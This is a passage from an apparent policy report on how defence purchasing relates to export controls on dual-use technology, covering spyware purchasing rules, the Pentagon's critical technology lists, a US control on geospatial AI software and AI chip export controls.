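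DAPA's decisions as a buyer affect its role in licensing. After consulting the trade ministry, it can designate a weapon as "defence industry material" to secure a reliable, high-quality supply for the armed forces. If the weapon is in one of the major categories, the manufacturer must get DAPA's permission to export it. The rule is mainly meant to protect South Korea's own supplies, but it gives the agency that depends on a weapon a say over who else receives it.

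DAPA also promotes exports. Grevatt reports in *Seoul pursues whole-of-government export strategy* that it devised a national strategy to increase them. Yoon (2026) reports in *South Korea extends export license exemption for defense maintenance parts* that the cabinet approved two changes in June 2026, which DAPA said reflected requests from exporters. Companies can now send spare parts to a customer without a new licence for five years after an approved sale, up from two. DAPA also has one month instead of two to approve technology transfer contracts. The spare parts go to customers that DAPA has already approved, which limits the risk, but the shorter deadline gives reviewers less time to examine new transfers of knowledge.

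There is little independent evidence on whether DAPA favours its suppliers. Lee describes a government that tries to balance export promotion with non-proliferation, but does not test whether DAPA's decisions achieve that balance. Having a joint agency also did not prevent suspicion from South Korea's main ally, the United States. Defense Industry Daily's *US-South Korea Rift?* cites a 2011 report in the newspaper Hankyoreh that American officials were investigating whether South Korea had copied US technology in several weapons, and that Washington had suspended some arms exports to it. The claims come from one newspaper, and the alleged copying concerns the protection of imported technology rather than export licensing.

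### Who would license AI software

The defence ministries of Israel, France and South Korea all have less control over dual-use software than over weapons. If a company in each country had developed the photograph software, and it matched an entry on that country's dual-use list, the office that licensed an export would depend on the country and sometimes on the customer.

| Country | Sale to a foreign army | Sale to a foreign port authority |
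|---|---|---|
| Israel | Defence ministry, through DECA | Economy ministry |
| France | Economy ministry, unless officials class the software as war material | Economy ministry |
| South Korea | DAPA | Trade ministry |

In Israel, DECA controls certain dual-use items if the customer or the use is military, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Israel Export Control Information*. In France, a committee of several ministries advises the economy ministry, but the rule that treats the forces' own equipment as particularly sensitive is part of the separate system for weapons. The French army could therefore buy the photograph software without changing how the economy ministry handled its export.

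The software might also not be on any control list. According to the law firm Hwawoo (2026), South Korea has a "catch-all" rule for unlisted goods, but it covers only those that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, such as missiles. Selling the software to a foreign army that wanted to find trucks would not trigger the rule. DAPA's power over military customers would not apply either, because it covers only listed items.

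Neither the French guide of 2026 nor the definitions in Israel's 2007 law mention AI. But the Israeli law lets the defence minister add dual-use equipment to the controlled list by order, without waiting for members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree. DECA has drafted an order requiring permits for some cyber security products, according to Globes' *Defense Ministry to require cyber export permits*. This suggests that the ministry is willing to control software in this way. It could do the same for an AI product that its own forces have started to use, but the licensing rules do not require anyone to consider this when the forces buy one.

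## Commercial spyware: a purchasing ban used to limit spread

In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware if the product or its maker posed certain risks, including misuse by a foreign government. Agencies now had to look at a company's other customers before buying from it, and a spyware company could lose the sale even if it had broken no export law. No rule requires the Army to look at a company's other customers when it buys the photograph software.

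### What spyware is and who buys it

Spyware gives its user remote access to a phone or computer without the owner's consent. The user can read messages, switch on the microphone or follow the owner's movements. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Graphite, from the Israeli-founded company Paragon Solutions, can break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026).

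Such products usually combine several software flaws to get past each layer of a phone's protection. The most useful flaws are "zero-days", which the phone's manufacturer has not yet had a chance to fix. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's researchers attributed half of the zero-day attacks they discovered in 2023 to spyware vendors.

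Many governments buy spyware because they lack the staff to build it, according to *Mythical Beasts*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) counted at least 74 countries that had bought and used it. Fourteen of the EU's 27 members had bought from NSO alone. Nobody knows what the market is worth, and Roberts, Herr and colleagues could find no source for the often-repeated figure of $12 billion a year.

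In 2013, before the main spyware scandal, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their export-control list of dual-use items. They revised the wording after security researchers objected. The listing did not limit what members' own police and intelligence agencies could buy.

### From the FBI's trial to NSO's listing

The FBI tried out Pegasus in late 2020 and the first half of 2021, according to New York Times reporting cited in Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). The Times also reported in 2022 that the Drug Enforcement Administration was using Graphite. Human Rights Watch (2024) writes that public pressure led the FBI to drop its plans to deploy Pegasus.

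In the summer of 2021 journalists revealed that governments had used Pegasus to spy on reporters and activists, causing what OCCRP's *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer* calls a global scandal. That November NSO, which makes Pegasus, and Candiru, another Israeli company, became the first spyware vendors on the US government's Entity List, which is also used against foreign buyers of advanced chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), both had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers.

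The Defense Department had its usual say in the listing, which restricted what Americans could sell to NSO but did not stop federal agencies from buying NSO's products.

Attacks on the government's own staff gave agencies a more direct reason to care. CircleID (2023) reports that spyware had targeted the phones of several US government personnel before Biden issued his order. The order states that foreign governments and individuals had used commercial spyware against American officials and government computers. Until then, these sales had mostly harmed people abroad, but now the products that American agencies were considering also threatened the agencies themselves.

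The order followed a year of work on the risks of spyware. A senior official told reporters that this work had found "a significant gap" in guidance across agencies, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *White House order sets restrictions on U.S. government use of commercial spyware*. Congress had also included spyware provisions in the defence authorisation acts for 2022 and 2023. Officials therefore appear to have started on a common rule for buyers only after the Pegasus revelations, which fits the crisis explanation, although the rule took well over a year to arrive.

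### The test for a banned product

The White House's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) restricts agencies' "operational use" of commercial spyware, meaning use to break into someone's device. An agency may not use a product this way if it finds, on credible information, that the product poses a significant security risk to the US government or a significant risk of improper use by foreigners. The order lists what may indicate such a risk and sets out checks that an agency must make before it buys.

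| What the agency looks at | What counts against the product |
|---|---|
| Attacks on the United States | A foreign government or person has used or acquired it to break into the computers of the US government or its staff |
| The vendor's handling of information | The vendor keeps, passes on or uses collected data without permission, or reveals non-public information about US government activities |
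| Control of the vendor | A foreign government or person that spies on the United States controls the vendor |
| Customers' conduct | A foreign customer has used any of the vendor's spyware to suppress dissent, or to track an American without legal safeguards |
| The customer list | The vendor supplies governments that the State Department's annual human rights reports credibly link to systematic repression |

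None of these facts leads automatically to a ban. The agency must also consider whether the vendor knew of the problem and whether it has done anything about it, such as cancelling a contract.

The last two rows of the table make non-proliferation part of the buying decision. They are meant to ensure that the government does not "contribute, directly or indirectly, to the proliferation of commercial spyware" that foreign governments have misused. Every six months, the Director of National Intelligence must issue a classified assessment of spyware vendors and their customers, including information from export controls and sanctions. Before buying, an agency must read the assessment and request any other relevant information. If new information arrives after the purchase, the agency must reconsider and, if the risk is significant, stop using the product.

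These rules meet the test for coordination because information from export-control and intelligence officials can stop a purchase. They also give vendors a reason to choose their customers more carefully. A spyware vendor can fail the 2023 test even if its own government licensed every sale, but it can improve its chances of passing by dropping a customer. The 1988 ban on Toshiba, by contrast, punished a past violation for a fixed three years.

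This incentive works only on vendors that value American business more than the customers they would have to give up. NSO seems to want that business. According to Michigan Public, the company wrote in a court filing that it was "reasonably foreseeable" that an American law enforcement or intelligence agency would use Pegasus.

The order's main weakness is that the agency that wants the spyware also judges the risk. One of six senior officials, such as the Defense Secretary or the Attorney General, must certify that the product is acceptable. The agency head must then notify the President's national security adviser, who has no explicit veto under the order, and wait up to seven days. The same six officials can waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances if there is no feasible alternative.

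The ban on use exempts testing and research, so an agency could probably still run a trial like the FBI's after completing the required pre-purchase checks. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023) notes that the order does not cover spyware the government makes itself and does not mention state or local police. The government also does not have to name banned products publicly, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether agencies apply the test consistently.

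### ICE's contract with Paragon

The best-documented test of the order began on 27 September 2024, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon* reports that the government suspended the contract on 8 October to decide whether it complied with the order. Since the order requires checks before a purchase, a suspension after signing suggests that ICE had skipped them or that the White House was not satisfied with them. The suspension also came a week after Wired reported on the contract, which suggests that press attention played a part.

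During the suspension, in late 2024, AE Industrial Partners, an American private equity firm, reportedly bought Paragon for $500 million to merge it with REDLattice, an American cybersecurity company. In early 2025, with the suspension still in place, WhatsApp found that about 90 of its users in various countries had been targets of Graphite. Researchers and Italian prosecutors confirmed that the targets included journalists and activists in Italy. Paragon said it had ended its contracts with Italian intelligence agencies after the authorities declined its offer to help find out whether anyone had used Graphite against a journalist.

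In August 2025 the Trump administration lifted the suspension. The digital rights group EFF described the order as banning spyware under foreign control, and argued that the American takeover had allowed ICE to get round it. But foreign control is only one of several grounds in the order, and it applies only when whoever controls the vendor is spying on the United States. An American vendor can still fail the order's test if its foreign customers spied on journalists. Paragon's break with Italy was a better argument for approval, because the order mentions cancelling a contract as one remedy. The government has not explained which argument, if any, it relied on.

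ICE closed the contract on 20 January 2026. On 1 April its acting director, Todd Lyons, told Democratic members of Congress that he had approved a commercial spyware tool for use against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations. He wrote that he had certified its use as complying with the order, but did not name the tool. The advocacy group Access Now says that ICE told Congress it had used Paragon's spyware.

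Lyons certified the tool, but for ICE, the order assigns certification to the Secretary of Homeland Security and does not let the Secretary delegate it. Unless the Secretary also certified the tool, ICE did not follow the order's procedure.

In May 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told NPR that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it. The department would not say whether ICE still had access to Paragon's tools or was using another vendor. In July Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate homeland security committee (HSGAC), asked ICE for the reports that the order requires agencies to send to the national security adviser. His letter says that ICE and its parent department had given no substantive answer to requests made in December and January (HSGAC, 2026). After a lawsuit, ICE released contract papers to the news site 404 Media, but most were heavily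 redacted, according to the site's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* (2026).

For about ten months, the White House used the order to hold up a contract that ICE had already signed. But the order is a presidential instruction to executive agencies, so its effect depends on how strictly the White House enforces it. Congress and the public have struggled even to find out which product ICE uses.

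### Sanctions and lobbying up to late 2026

In 2024 the Biden administration's Treasury also imposed financial sanctions on people and companies connected with Intellexa, the maker of the spyware Predator. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three senior figures linked to the company. Two months later a Greek court convicted one of them in connection with abuses of Predator.

The restrictions on NSO have lasted longer. The company was still on the Entity List in May 2026, and Michigan Public reports that getting off the list is thought to be its highest priority. NSO has spent close to $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020. In late 2025 it announced that American investors had acquired it and that its new chairman was David Friedman, President Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel.

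An October 2025 court order also bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp, and NSO is appealing it. The judge who issued the order cut the damages NSO owed from about $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

A dispute in Poland bears on the order's test. On 2 December 2026, Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO "had full access" to information that the previous Polish government had collected with Pegasus. The day before, prosecutors had announced charges against nine people over the spyware's use. NSO has long denied having such access and did not respond to requests for comment (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). If Tusk is right and NSO had no permission to use the data, an American agency would have to count that access against Pegasus, even though the victims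 were Polish.

*White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 directed officials to create a programme giving private companies a larger part in hacking. The 2023 order already forbids an agency from having a third party use spyware that the agency has found too risky to use itself. Whether this ban covers the new programme will depend on who chooses the tools and who asks for the work.

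### Whether the market shrank

The available counts of the spyware market have risen since the United States began its restrictions. The Atlantic Council has produced the fullest counts, and *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extended the council's first dataset by a year, to the end of 2024. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has separately estimated how many countries buy spyware and similar tools.

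| What was counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors, investors, suppliers and others in the Atlantic Council's sample | 435, up to 2023 | 561, up to 2024 |
| Vendors in the same sample | 49 | Four more added |
| American investors in the same sample | 11 | 31 |
| Countries that had bought spyware or similar tools | More than 80, in 2023 | About 100, in 2026 |

The rise in the Atlantic Council's total exaggerates the growth of the market. Of the 130 organisations and people that Graham and colleagues added, only 43 were new in 2024. The rest were mostly older ones found through a wider search, including ten resellers and brokers in Mexico. The sample also shows companies entering the market better than it shows them leaving, because the researchers counted a company as active if they found no sign in 2024 that it was either active or closed.

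The British figures have a different problem. Lawfare notes that the 2023 estimate covered purchases over the previous decade. Such a running total rises whenever a new country buys but does not fall when an old customer stops.

The order was meant to change whom vendors sell to, and none of these figures measures that. Vendors do not publish their customer lists, and the Atlantic Council's data end less than two years after Biden signed the order. There is also no way to know how fast the market would have grown without it.

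Some signs suggest that the restrictions mattered to vendors. Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions* concludes that the American measures worked for a time before vendors returned. NSO's lobbying suggests that being on the Entity List harms the company, although some of the spending came before the listing. Paragon dropped its Italian customer while its ICE contract was suspended, which fits the incentive the order created, but the company gave a different reason.

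Middlemen make it harder for a buyer to apply the test. The resellers in Mexico appear to have used misleading contracts to hide what they were selling and that it came from NSO. The order covers anyone who resells, brokers or rebrands spyware, but an agency can only weigh a vendor's record if it knows who the vendor is.

American investment also undermines the policy. In early 2025 an American company, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru, which had been on the Entity List since 2021. Graham and colleagues see this as a gap in enforcement. Lawfare's *Good News* argues instead that American investment is a chance to gain more control over the industry. Paragon's experience gives little support to that argument so far, since its American owner stopped answering Senator Ron Wyden's staff when they tried to arrange a briefing.

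### What carries over to AI

The order's central idea would be easy to apply to military AI. The Army could ask who else used the photograph software and what they did with it. Export control officials could supply some of the answers, as they do for spyware. The Army would have to ask before signing, while the company still had a reason to change its plans.

But the threat of losing the sale would probably be less effective. Spyware vendors sell mainly to governments, so exclusion from the American market costs them much of their potential business. The photograph company also sells to insurers and port authorities, and the largest AI companies sell to businesses and the public worldwide. Such a company might give up the Army's contract and keep its other customers.

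A stolen copy of a spyware product loses its value as phone makers fix the flaws it depends on. Amnesty International told CyberScoop that Pegasus also needs close, continuing work between NSO and its customers. A vendor under pressure from Washington can therefore make its product useless to a customer by withdrawing support. An AI company that keeps its model on its own servers can do much the same, but not once a customer has the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The buyer would therefore have to raise concerns about spread before the company released or sold the weights.

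Misuse of spyware is also easier to recognise than misuse of AI. WhatsApp could identify targets of Graphite, and researchers could confirm that journalists' phones had been attacked. If a rival army used the photograph software to find a truck, the truck would carry no trace of the program. A general-purpose AI model has so many users that some foreign customer has almost certainly misused it, so a literal copy of the order's test would count against nearly every supplier. A workable test would have to focus on customers that the supplier knowingly served and could have refused.

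Agencies can often do without a particular spyware product, and some can build their own, but armed forces that relied on two or three AI companies would be closer to the Army's position with ITT. They would have a strong reason to use a waiver like the one in the 2023 order, and the companies would know this.

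## American lists of critical technologies: trying to act before a crisis

The United States has long tried to stop sensitive technologies from spreading by listing them in advance, but the Pentagon and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have kept separate lists. A shared list could connect buying and export control without waiting for a crisis. If the Army's buyers and BIS worked from the same list, the Army's interest in the photograph software could lead BIS to consider a control before the company had any foreign customer.

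### GAO's high-risk finding

In January 2007 GAO, Congress's audit office, added the protection of critical technologies to its list of high-risk government activities. Its *High-Risk Update* covered eight programmes in this area. Two of them license exports, one for arms and one for dual-use goods. Others review foreign investment, run government arms sales, decide which military secrets foreign governments may see, check that contractors guard classified information, and make weapons harder to reverse-engineer. The eighth, run by the Pentagon, listed militarily critical technologies.

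GAO blamed the weaknesses largely on poor coordination, inefficiency and a lack of systematic evaluation. Commerce and State, for example, had not settled which of them controlled certain missile technology, so exporters had to work out whose restrictions applied. Members of the foreign investment committee, CFIUS, disagreed about what counted as a threat to national security. The military services had different ideas of which technologies were critical, so one weapon might be protected against reverse engineering while another containing the same technology was not, leaving the technology in both exposed.

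GAO argued that the attacks of September 2001, a more global economy and faster innovation had made decades-old programmes outdated. It did not base the designation on a particular leak.

The finding only partly supports the claim that buyers and controllers rarely coordinate. GAO mostly described disagreements among controllers, and none of the eight programmes chooses what the armed forces buy. The Pentagon also took part in all eight, so the departments had contact with it.

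GAO's *Critical Technologies* (2015) found progress within individual programmes but no forum that brought all eight together. State Department officials could attend a Pentagon steering group on arms transfers but could not vote, and Commerce's export control officials had no direct part in it. When GAO discussed putting one agency in charge, the departments worried about which of them would lead. GAO instead recommended stronger collaboration and suggested starting with an annual meeting, and all six departments agreed.

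The same audit describes a Pentagon scheme, "Defense Exportability Features", that did reach buyers early. Weapon programmes learned what they had to do about reverse engineering and foreign sales at the design stage, rather than after a decision to sell. Hegseth's 2025 plan to require exportability therefore had a precedent.

### The Pentagon's own lists

A 1979 export control law required the Pentagon to identify the technologies most important to national security. The Pentagon published the resulting Militarily Critical Technologies List from 1980 to 2011, originally to help officials decide on export licences. In principle, the list gave licensing officials regular access to military knowledge for three decades, so they did not need a crisis to obtain it.

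By the end, the list had grown into a survey of military science around the world and was not much use for that purpose. FreightWaves reported an earlier GAO finding that the lists were largely out of date and of "questionable value", mainly because the Pentagon rarely updated them. After publication stopped, some Pentagon offices used the State and Commerce export control lists, which the Pentagon had been supposed to inform, to learn which technologies were critical.

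In 2018 Congress repealed the old requirement and ordered a new annual list of critical acquisition programmes, technologies, manufacturing capabilities and research areas. The Pentagon had already been compiling a classified list of this kind and released a version in May 2019. It sent the list to the heads of the military departments and to its under secretaries, and relied on them to pass it on.

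GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* (2021) traced where that list went. The Army, Navy and Air Force confirmed receiving it, as did the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), which reviews export licences for the Pentagon. Officials at Commerce, State and the Treasury said they had not received it, and officials in the Pentagon's own arms sales programme could not recall seeing it. DTSA could therefore use the list when commenting on a licence application, but BIS, which is part of Commerce, could not use it when deciding which products should need a licence.

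Some of the list's contents may have reached BIS anyway. Pentagon licensing officials told GAO that they often discussed their priorities with other departments, including while drafting export controls. GAO replied that unless the list was formally distributed, nobody could be sure these conversations covered everything on it.

The 2019 list did not help buyers much either. Navy officials found its entries too vague to guide protection. Army officials had no clear instructions for distributing it and worried that sending it too widely would create a security risk.

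A task force set up in October 2018 redesigned the process. Under its 2020 instructions, each part of the Pentagon had to rank its programmes by how much their loss would harm military missions, then identify the exact elements that needed protection. If one sensor on a weapon was critical, only the sensor would go on the list. The task force would then assign protective measures, such as requiring a contractor to log which employees had access to sensitive information.

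The list could change purchases, because military officials said it would help them decide which security clauses to put in contracts. But programme offices would have to pay for the security measures, and the task force had not considered the cost when designing them. Officials also said that treating security as seriously as cost, schedule and performance would require a change of culture. Their comments fit the explanation that buyers give less attention to the spread of technology because leaders judge them on other things.

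The Pentagon fixed the distribution problem quickly, prompted by an audit rather than a breach or scandal. According to GAO, it told recipients in January 2021 to pass the 2020 list to other relevant agencies, and it planned to do the same every year.

Progress since then has been slower. GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025) kept the protection of critical technologies on the high-risk list, with all its ratings unchanged since 2023. The Pentagon was sharing its list as needed, but it did not know what its protective measures would cost. It also still had no way to assess whether they worked, although GAO had recommended developing one in 2021. A more recent GAO report describes a similar difficulty with decisions about releasing technology to foreign buyers. Several offices with different powers share those decisions, and the Pentagon was considering a common record of past ones.

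Even if the list were better distributed, it would still omit many commercial products. GAO describes the Pentagon's critical technologies as efforts that the Pentagon funds. The photograph company developed its software with money from insurers, so the software would not have fit that description until the Army started paying for it. The company also could not consult a classified list to check. The Treasury told GAO that a public list would give private firms a clearer idea of what the government wanted to protect.

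### Section 1758 and the 14 categories

The 2018 export control law was part of the same act that ordered the Pentagon's new list. Section 1758 of the law requires agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security but that existing controls do not cover. This requirement was an attempt at anticipatory governance, meaning rules set up before harm occurs. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) places it within a wider reform of foreign investment review.

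The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* requires the President to set up a permanent process for identifying these technologies and to lead it with the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The process must draw on public and classified information, foreign investment cases and advice from a technical committee. That committee must look for technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years, and at least half of its members should have security clearances.

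Before choosing a technology, officials must consider three things:

- how far other countries have developed it
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States
- whether controls would actually limit its spread abroad

Commerce then sets the control, which must at least require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo, with some exceptions. The State Department must propose the same control to the relevant international group. If the group has not adopted it after three years, American officials can decide whether to keep the American control. Commerce must also report every 180 days to several congressional committees, including the armed services committees that oversee Pentagon buying.

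Congress ordered two lists of important technologies in one act. It said the Pentagon's new list could inform other agencies but did not require BIS to use it. The law does not mention that list among the sources of information, although officials are free to use other sources.

In November 2018 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public how to identify emerging technologies. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) proposed 14 categories to examine: biotechnology, AI, navigation and timing, microprocessors, advanced computing, data analytics, quantum technology, logistics, 3D printing, robotics, brain–computer interfaces, hypersonics, advanced materials and surveillance. The AI category alone had 11 examples, including computer vision, reinforcement learning, machine translation, scheduling and game playing.

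BIS's categories may have come partly from a defence procurement office. Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018) noted that they largely matched the technologies in a report on China by DIUx, as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was then called. If BIS worked from that report, procurement officials helped decide which technologies export-control officials considered, but the overlap does not prove that it did. The categories were also only a basis for public comment, so including a technology in them did not create a new licence requirement.

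### Why the process went slowly

A congressional commission on China later criticised Commerce for failing to carry out the 2018 law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. Commerce was supposed to list emerging and foundational technologies and use the lists to decide on further controls. It had asked for comments on both, including on foundational technologies in August 2020, but the commission found that the lists still did not exist.

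One cause was the wording of the law. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* explains that Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational", say how to tell them apart, or require different treatment for them. BIS still asked the public about both terms, hoping that definitions would help it find technologies to control. In May 2022 it dropped the distinction and began calling them all "Section 1758 technologies". It proposed controls on four marine toxins the same day, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS's New Approach to Identifying "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2022).

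The breadth of the categories probably caused delay too, because "computer vision" is a field of research and an exporter needs a description precise enough to compare with a product. For each candidate technology, officials from several departments also had to judge what foreign competitors could already make and how much a control would hurt American firms. BIS now has an office for this work. According to its *Emerging Technology Division* page, staff use intelligence and trade data to assess a technology's maturity, supply chain and availability abroad.

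BIS had the legal power to act quickly. Section 1758 allows interim controls, and BIS had created a separate fast procedure in 2012. It used the 2012 procedure, not section 1758, to control a particular kind of AI software.

### The control on geospatial image software

In January 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to export certain software that analyses images of the earth's surface. The rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), applied to exports to every country except Canada and took effect on the day it was published. BIS accepted public comments afterwards.

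The rule covered software designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model often used to recognise images. The software had to do all of the following:

1. Let the user mark objects on a screen, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples that contain the object and examples that do not.
2. Adjust the examples that contain the object to reduce differences in scale, colour and rotation.
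3. Train the network to detect the object from both sets of examples.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in other images.

If the photograph software in the earlier illustration did all four things, its sale to the Southeast Asian port authority would have needed a licence from 6 January 2020, and Defense could have reviewed the application. The rule would not have covered a version that already recognised trucks but that customers could not train to recognise anything else, although a foreign army might find it just as useful for locating American trucks. It also would not have covered a program built on another type of neural network.

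The control was also temporary. Software stays in this holding category for a year unless BIS extends the period, which requires the government to propose an international control. BIS planned to take the matter to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Without an extension or a permanent place on the control list, the software would drop to EAR99 and usually need no licence (Hogan Lovells, *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software*, 2020). BIS extended the control for another year in January 2021 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021).

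Defense and State had to agree before BIS could control the software. The departments acted either because the software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or for foreign policy reasons. The rule does not mention a leak, a scandal or a hostile army already using such a program. Officials may have had classified reasons for concern, but the public evidence suggests that the Pentagon helped make this control early, without a crisis.

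The rule did not affect buying, however, and it gives no sign that a purchase had prompted the control.

### Whether the lists changed decisions on the other side

The Pentagon's lists and the export controls differ in who makes them and in what happens to a technology on them.

| List | Who decides | What listing does | Link to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militarily Critical Technologies List, public from 1980 to 2011 | Pentagon | Provides a technical reference for licensing | Intended to guide licences, but largely out of date |
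| Critical programmes and technologies list, released in 2019 | Pentagon | Guides protection of work the Pentagon funds | Did not reach Commerce in 2019; formal sharing began in 2021 |
| Controls under section 1758 of the 2018 law | Commerce, with Defense, State and Energy | Requires an export licence | Defense helps to choose technologies, but buyers have no new duties |

There is little public evidence that the Pentagon's current list has changed an export control. Commerce officials told GAO in 2020 that they expected to use the next version to find dual-use items that belonged on the control list, and State officials hoped to use it in a similar way for arms. GAO's 2025 update confirms that the Pentagon shares the list but gives no example of a control that resulted. If the list had led to a control, BIS might not say so, because the list is classified.

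The influence in the other direction is easier to see. After 2011, Pentagon offices used the export lists by default because they had no authoritative list of their own. This may have affected how they protected some weapons, but it did not lead them to consider whether a technology would spread when choosing what to buy. Section 1758 does not change that. If BIS controlled exports of the photograph software, the Army would not have to change its contract or check whether the company had other customers.

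Section 1758 may also miss finished products like this one. Under the law, Commerce need not require a licence for the sale of a finished item that a company generally offers to its customers. Commerce may still require one, as it did under its other powers for the geospatial software. But the exception means that the law's requirements are weakest for the products of technology push.

### The case for listing slowly

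BIS had good reasons not to control all 14 categories at once. A licence requirement for machine translation or scheduling software would have covered many ordinary products. The November 2018 notice said controls should not harm American leadership in science and manufacturing, and it excluded fundamental research that was already outside the export rules. If foreign firms sell an equivalent product, an American control reduces American firms' sales without keeping the technology from anyone.

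A listing can burden even a company that exports nothing. Crowell & Moring pointed out that it could require companies to declare foreign investments to the government. A start-up might therefore lose investors over a technology whose military value is still uncertain. The Wassenaar members' revision of their "intrusion software" listing is a reason for caution.

These arguments justify narrow controls better than they justify years without lists. The geospatial rule took effect less than 17 months after the 2018 law and did not cover most image-recognition software. Its narrowness limited the cost to industry but also made the control easy to avoid with a slightly different product. To cover more, officials would have had to accept more harm to civilian sales or find something easier to define. AI chips, which BIS began to restrict in October 2022, are easier to define because their performance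 can be measured, whereas a rule for software has to describe what the program does.

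## AI chips: export controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States began blocking sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment needed to make them. This decision is the strongest challenge to the view that governments control technology only after a crisis, because no leak or scandal had forced it. Later events weaken that challenge somewhat, since two administrations rewrote the rules several times and the latest version appeared in November 2026, during a scandal around the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

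### Why chips are easier to control than software

AI chips are easier to control than AI software, which a company can copy for free and send abroad in minutes. Only a few factories can make the chips, and they depend on machines from a small number of American, Dutch and Japanese companies. Officials can measure a chip's speed, set a legal limit on it and count shipments. Training a leading AI model also takes thousands of chips, so smuggling a suitcase full of them makes little difference.

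Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls also cover a chip made abroad if its maker used American technology, software or chipmaking equipment, as Lawfare explains. Without that rule, a Chinese company could have had its own advanced designs made in Taiwan and shipped home without an American licence.

A chip designer can design just below whatever limit an export rule sets. A customer can also rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country without importing a chip. Much of the later rule-writing was meant to close these gaps.

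### What the October 2022 rule restricted

The first restrictions, on high-end chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, became public on 1 September 2022, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). The full policy followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists its main parts. Exporters now needed a licence to send China:

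- advanced computing chips, and computers that contain them
- listed items for use in a supercomputer
- equipment and other items for factories that make advanced chips

Americans also needed a licence to help such factories. The rule defined an advanced factory by its products, such as logic chips of the 16-nanometre generation or below and flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case.

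Before 2022 the United States had relied more on forbidding chip sales to military customers. American companies obeyed, but resellers inside China passed the chips on to the armed forces, according to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. The 2022 rule therefore covered all of China. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) compare its effect to "an economic bomb".

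### The forecast behind it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives a military justification for the controls. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, intelligence and jamming. It also said that supercomputers helped China design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. China had announced that it planned to lead the world in AI by 2030.

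At a public briefing a week later, BIS linked the controls to a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies (Arnold & Porter, *US Government Expands Export Controls*, 2022). The controls rested on a forecast that whoever had the most computing power would have the best AI, and that AI would matter a great deal in war. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls this "bureaucratic foresight" because officials acted before ChatGPT made the importance of AI obvious.

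The rule responded partly to things China was already doing, since BIS cited China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to use the technology in harmful ways. Events elsewhere mattered too. The NZ Herald reports that Russia's war in Ukraine and China's own military actions had made an invasion of Taiwan seem more real to American officials. The rule thus followed a growing threat rather than a breach or scandal over chips. This fits the second half of Nelson's sentence, about a security threat that forces the two sides together, and Johansen and Kruck's prediction that binding rules appear when technology and rivalry both intensify.

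BIS also declined to use section 1758 for its controls on chipmaking equipment, the government's most important early control. Congress had designed that procedure in 2018 to control emerging technologies early, but it would have required a public comment period, and BIS considered the matter too urgent.

### The Pentagon's part in 2022

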